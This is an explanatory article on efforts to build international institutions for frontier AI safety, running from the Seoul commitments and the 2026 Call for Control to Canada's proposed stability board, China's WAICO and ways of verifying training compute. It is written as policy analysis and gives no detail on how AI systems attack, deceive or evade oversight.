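Just before the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of leading AI scientists said governments' efforts were far too small given the progress many experts expected. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications concerned safety, according to the University of Oxford (2024).

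Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit that would state what level of risk from a model it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

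The companies only partly kept the first promise. By March 2025, the research organisation METR had found published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. The second promise is harder to judge because each company set its own limits and no outside body checked them. California later made such frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers, but did not require them to state the point at which a developer would stop.

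France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and the environment. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. US Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 took "people, planet and progress" as its themes, and one of its seven working groups covered safety. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

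The wider agenda gave more countries a reason to attend, since few can do much about frontier models while all must deal with AI's effects on work and public services. But it left less time for the dangers that had prompted the first meeting. In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported. By early December 2026, governments had not done so.

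### The September call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN on 21 September 2026. Its text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), refers to AI systems that had recently broken into real-world systems. It makes three requests:

- companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access;
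- governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help every region obtain scientific expertise;
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The first signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States and China did not sign. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative on the day the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

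The Call is a political statement. It creates no agency and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026), and it contains nothing on funding or open-weight models. Its request to companies for "mandatory" testing is also odd, because only a government can make a test mandatory for all of them.

The power to convene states would matter because governments currently have no agreement on when they must discuss a dangerous model. A meeting would be most useful while the developer still controlled the model's weights. If the developer had already published them, the states could only discuss how to defend themselves.

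Some developers have asked for more than the Call does. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, and Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies later urged the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

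### Canada's technology stability board

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, proposed a "technology stability board" in mid-September, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended. Solomon discussed the proposal with other G7 ministers on 22 September, and had raised AI safety with G20 ministers a few days earlier (Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*).

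Canada has not announced who would belong to the board, who would pay for it or what would happen to a model that failed. On 3 December, days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems, Solomon said that the board had become more urgent. When reporters asked whether the board would definitely go ahead, he said only that Canada was working with its allies, according to Global News (2026).

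Testing before release would suit open-weight models better than the Call's emergency meetings would, because it could find a danger while the developer could still withhold the weights. But a board without legal powers could not make developers submit their models for testing.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's project is further along. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

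WAICO had 38 founding states by 12 August, none of them in the G7 or the EU. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. China was the first founder to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

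Russia's foreign ministry published the agreement, and Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who advises on the BRICS group of countries, analysed it in Kommersant. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its permanent organs are a council and a secretariat. Each state has one vote on the council, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority. With 38 members, 26 could therefore outvote the other twelve, even if China were among them.

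Voting in WAICO is less equal than it looks, because officials who draft proposals can influence a decision before anyone votes. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and the agreement requires it to consider regional balance when choosing staff but doesn't set a fixed rotation. WAICO also has no permanent body of independent experts, though it plans to help align technical standards.

WAICO's members pay annual dues, and it can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals if its council approves. Sytnik notes that the agreement doesn't limit how much one donor can give or require a public register of gifts. A Chinese AI company could therefore become a major funder of an organisation that works on standards for the company's products.

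WAICO has few of the powers that the Call's supporters want. Its main functions are harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Its members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. Neither Sytnik's analysis nor the Chinese announcements describe any power to inspect a developer or stop a release.

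WAICO's support for open weights may also conflict with Chinese policy. The export controls Beijing proposed in October could restrict the weights of China's most capable models, so other members might receive only older or smaller ones.

| | Institution in the September call | Technology stability board | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | UN member states | Not announced | 38 founders by August 2026, none from the G7 or EU |
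| Powers | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Evaluate models before release | Coordinate standards, training and joint projects |
| Funding | Not specified | Not announced | Annual dues, voluntary gifts and project income |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | No policy announced | Support for an open-source ecosystem |
| Status in early December 2026 | A request to explore the idea | Under discussion | Signed, with China the first to ratify |

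Countries can support more than one of these projects. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* lists Kenya and South Africa, which both signed the Call, among the founders of WAICO. Of the countries in the earlier advertisement example, Kenya is in both groups, Germany has signed only the Call, Brazil has joined only WAICO, and the United States, where the developer is based, is in neither group.

Countries may find it harder to support both sides. Kazakhstan has signed the Call, helped found WAICO and joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on supply chains for chips and AI. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that it could exclude countries that also join the Chinese system.

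### A stronger plan centred on the UN

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, supported a more ambitious plan in November 2025. In their report for the organisation, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh propose a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. It would set standards, publicly assess whether states and international organisations kept their commitments, and provide binding ways to settle disputes. It would also gradually add binding rules through treaties.

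The plan borrows from several existing systems, including the UN's climate panel, civil aviation and the peer reviews that countries conduct under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Experts would discuss routine risks, leaving those that could affect whole societies to ministers or heads of government.

As written, this proposal is much stronger than WAICO, which the same report praises as a Chinese contribution to governance. The report's contributors included Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, so some large Chinese companies were at least willing to be associated with proposals for outside audits. One of its two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the Scientific Panel that can alert the EU's AI Office to dangerous models. But a General Assembly mandate would not oblige the United States or China to admit inspectors, and each would have to accept that duty separately by treaty.

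### What inspectors would have to check

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh put the lack of effective verification first among the obstacles to international AI agreements. States might agree, for example, that no developer could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until independent testers had approved it. Inspectors would then have to find the computers, establish what had been run on them, and make sure the testers received the right model.

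Large training runs are difficult to hide. If an advanced chip averages 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would need about 29,000 chips and perhaps 40 megawatts of electricity to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. Chip sales, power use and satellite images could help inspectors find an undeclared site of that size.

A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 2,900 such chips and four megawatts. Lowering the threshold to cover more models would therefore make violations easier to hide. This is a serious problem because most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below 10^26 operations, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December.

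Inspectors would then have to check how developers used the declared chips. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a short fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors would compare the fingerprints from a sample of chips with those records. They could also repeat small parts of a run to make sure the records were genuine.

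Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run used a fraction *p* of the declared chips, a random sample of *n* chips would include at least one from the run with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a secret run on 20,000 out of a million chips (*p* = 0.02), a sample of 150 would give a 95% chance of detection. This works only if the chips record their use accurately and the owner has declared them all.

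Developers and governments would want to protect their secrets during these checks. A developer's weights may be worth billions of dollars, and its data centre may do confidential work for the military. One solution is to repeat the calculations inside the data centre, on an offline machine that both sides have examined. Only the result would leave the building, such as whether the records matched. The tested model's fingerprint could later be used to check that the developer had released the same model.

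In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check whether states comply with such agreements, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. If one failed, the others could serve as backups. But Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies, and that governments could abuse such monitoring.

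Even a working inspection system would have gaps. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had tested an open-weight model before publishing it, but they could not determine how people changed their copies afterwards. They would also struggle to distinguish a forbidden experiment from ordinary commercial use of the same chips. Confirming that a test took place would not show that it measured the right danger.

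### Are nuclear inspections a good model?

Some experts want an AI agreement similar to nuclear arms control, with mutual limits and verification, according to Fortune (2026). Rivals can accept close inspection when both benefit, as the United States and Russia did under the New START treaty, which let each country inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. But Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

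The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It can measure that material, an advantage that AI inspectors would lack. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Removing plutonium from a store reduces the amount there, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Chips are more like nuclear material because they are physical and only a few companies can make the best ones, but they also have millions of harmless uses.

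The nuclear system is also unequal. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian sites they choose. An AI body with the same arrangement would inspect Kenya but largely exempt the leading American and Chinese developers. If the IAEA finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action.

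### Are bank regulators a better one?

The Financial Stability Board would be easier to copy. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and territories and the EU. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. Its members agree on recommendations, review one another's progress and publish an annual list of about 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world economy. National regulators then make those banks hold extra capital.

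Bank regulators can write international recommendations into national rules and ultimately revoke a bank's licence. The United States has no such regulator for AI developers, so Canada's board could recommend that a company delay a model, but no American agency would have clear authority to enforce the recommendation. The EU's AI Office could act on it, but only for the EU market.

Shared rules can be slow to take effect even when regulators have those powers. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom all missed the agreed January 2023 date for implementing the last part of the global bank capital rules. A board with a similar timetable for AI might not finish discussing a model before it became obsolete.

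Both the United States and China belong to the Financial Stability Board. An AI safety board made up only of G7 countries would exclude China, where many of the leading open-weight models are developed. Canada could start with willing allies and admit others later, but China might then see the board's standards as rules written by its rivals.

### The American case against international control

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). There are serious reasons for this position. Countries without a frontier developer could vote for limits that burden American companies far more than themselves. Inspectors might leak secrets, and the United States could lose its lead if it obeyed an agreement while China cheated.

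A body could deal with the first problem through its voting rules. At the International Monetary Fund, major decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5%, can block them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who note that requiring a larger majority makes it harder to exploit a minority but also harder to decide anything.

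Fear that China would cheat is a stronger reason to reject unverified promises than to reject research into verification, because the United States would need that technology before it could safely make any agreement. The two countries have already agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, so Washington does not oppose all cooperation with China on safety.

Another objection is that global rules would protect the largest companies from competition. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused some Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". Gomez competes with those companies, but the risk is real if they help to write the tests. Applying the rules only to the most capable models and using evaluators who take no money from developers would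 reduce that risk.

### Would slowing down freeze the ranking?

China supports international institutions but objects to restrictions that could hold back its development. In Shanghai, President Xi urged countries to embrace open-source AI and not to stretch the concept of national security too far. He was referring mainly to American controls on chips, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. From Beijing's point of view, an agreement to slow down could make the American lead permanent if those controls stayed in place. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, also suspected that those leading in AI wanted everyone behind them to slow down "so they can stay in first place".

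That would depend on what the agreement limited. A fixed limit on training compute would favour the companies with the best algorithms. If states instead agreed to pause at a certain level of capability, the leader would reach it first and have to wait while competitors caught up. China might gain from such a pause, provided the United States could not evade it.

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the Call does not propose a slowdown. China could therefore support shared testing and incident reports without accepting any limit on development. It would be harder to persuade China to open its data centres to inspectors from countries that refuse to sell it their best chips.

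### Seats for poorer countries

Guterres attended the founding of WAICO and said "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). About 90% of the world's specialised AI data-centre capacity was in two countries in 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian opinion article *How Waico is democratising AI* (2026). A safety body run by rich countries could protect that advantage while telling others which models they may use.

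WAICO is appealing because it promises practical help. China has pledged 5,000 training and seminar places over five years and plans to provide an AI weather-warning system to 30 more countries. AI Central cites a study that compared WAICO with 15 existing AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones made development its main concern.

Supporters of a smaller body could argue that the states with frontier developers have to agree first, and that negotiations among 193 countries could take years. This is a persuasive reason to let those states decide how to inspect a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou. It does not justify excluding other countries from decisions about which harms to test for, since a developer in California may care little about a fault that appears only in Swahili.

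A body could have a small group run inspections while a wider membership chose the priorities for testing and received the results. The Financial Stability Board already consults non-members through regional groups, including one for sub-Saharan Africa to which Kenya belongs. Poorer countries would still need money for experts and computers, however, or they would be members without the means to check what others told them. WAICO's equal votes have the same weakness, because they do not give poorer members the chips needed for such checks.

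### Waiting for a crisis

Chatham House, the British think tank, expects real coordination on AI only after a crisis. This view has considerable historical support. Governments created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking collapse, and strengthened nuclear inspections after discovering Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. The Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents of summer 2026 led to the Call within weeks, but not to an institution.

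The same history also shows why governments should prepare in advance. Countries adopted a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents five months after Chernobyl in April 1986. They could move so quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on the subject the year before. The Financial Stability Board likewise grew out of a weaker forum founded in 1999.

Governments could do similar work on AI now by developing inspection equipment, agreeing on a few tests and drafting a treaty to adopt later. This would cost little compared with limiting AI development, and countries could do it without American support. Preparation is especially important because an AI crisis might leave little time to negotiate. If someone published the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon, an agreement reached six months later would not recover the copies.

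### Europe's renewed push after the midterms

The EU has become more hopeful about an agreement since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Brussels expects President Trump's weaker position and voters' anger at technology companies to help. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees working with Congress as a chance to discuss global rules, though she expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

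In September, von der Leyen proposed that the EU work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on testing models, verification and early warnings. The November open letter that called for checks on developers' claims also asks EU leaders to support Canada's board. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and fine them, which Canada cannot do, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit how the office could share what it learned.

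Congress can do less for the EU than the EU hopes. It could pass a law that requires American developers to submit to independent audits or that pays for American experts to join a testing body, but the president could veto it. The president also negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only if two-thirds of the senators voting support it. Democrats will be eleven seats short of the 67 they would need if every senator voted.

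The United States could also keep a technology stability board off the G7's agenda when it takes over the presidency in 2027. The United Kingdom, which started the summits at Bletchley Park, will chair the G20 that year, and the G20 includes both the United States and China.
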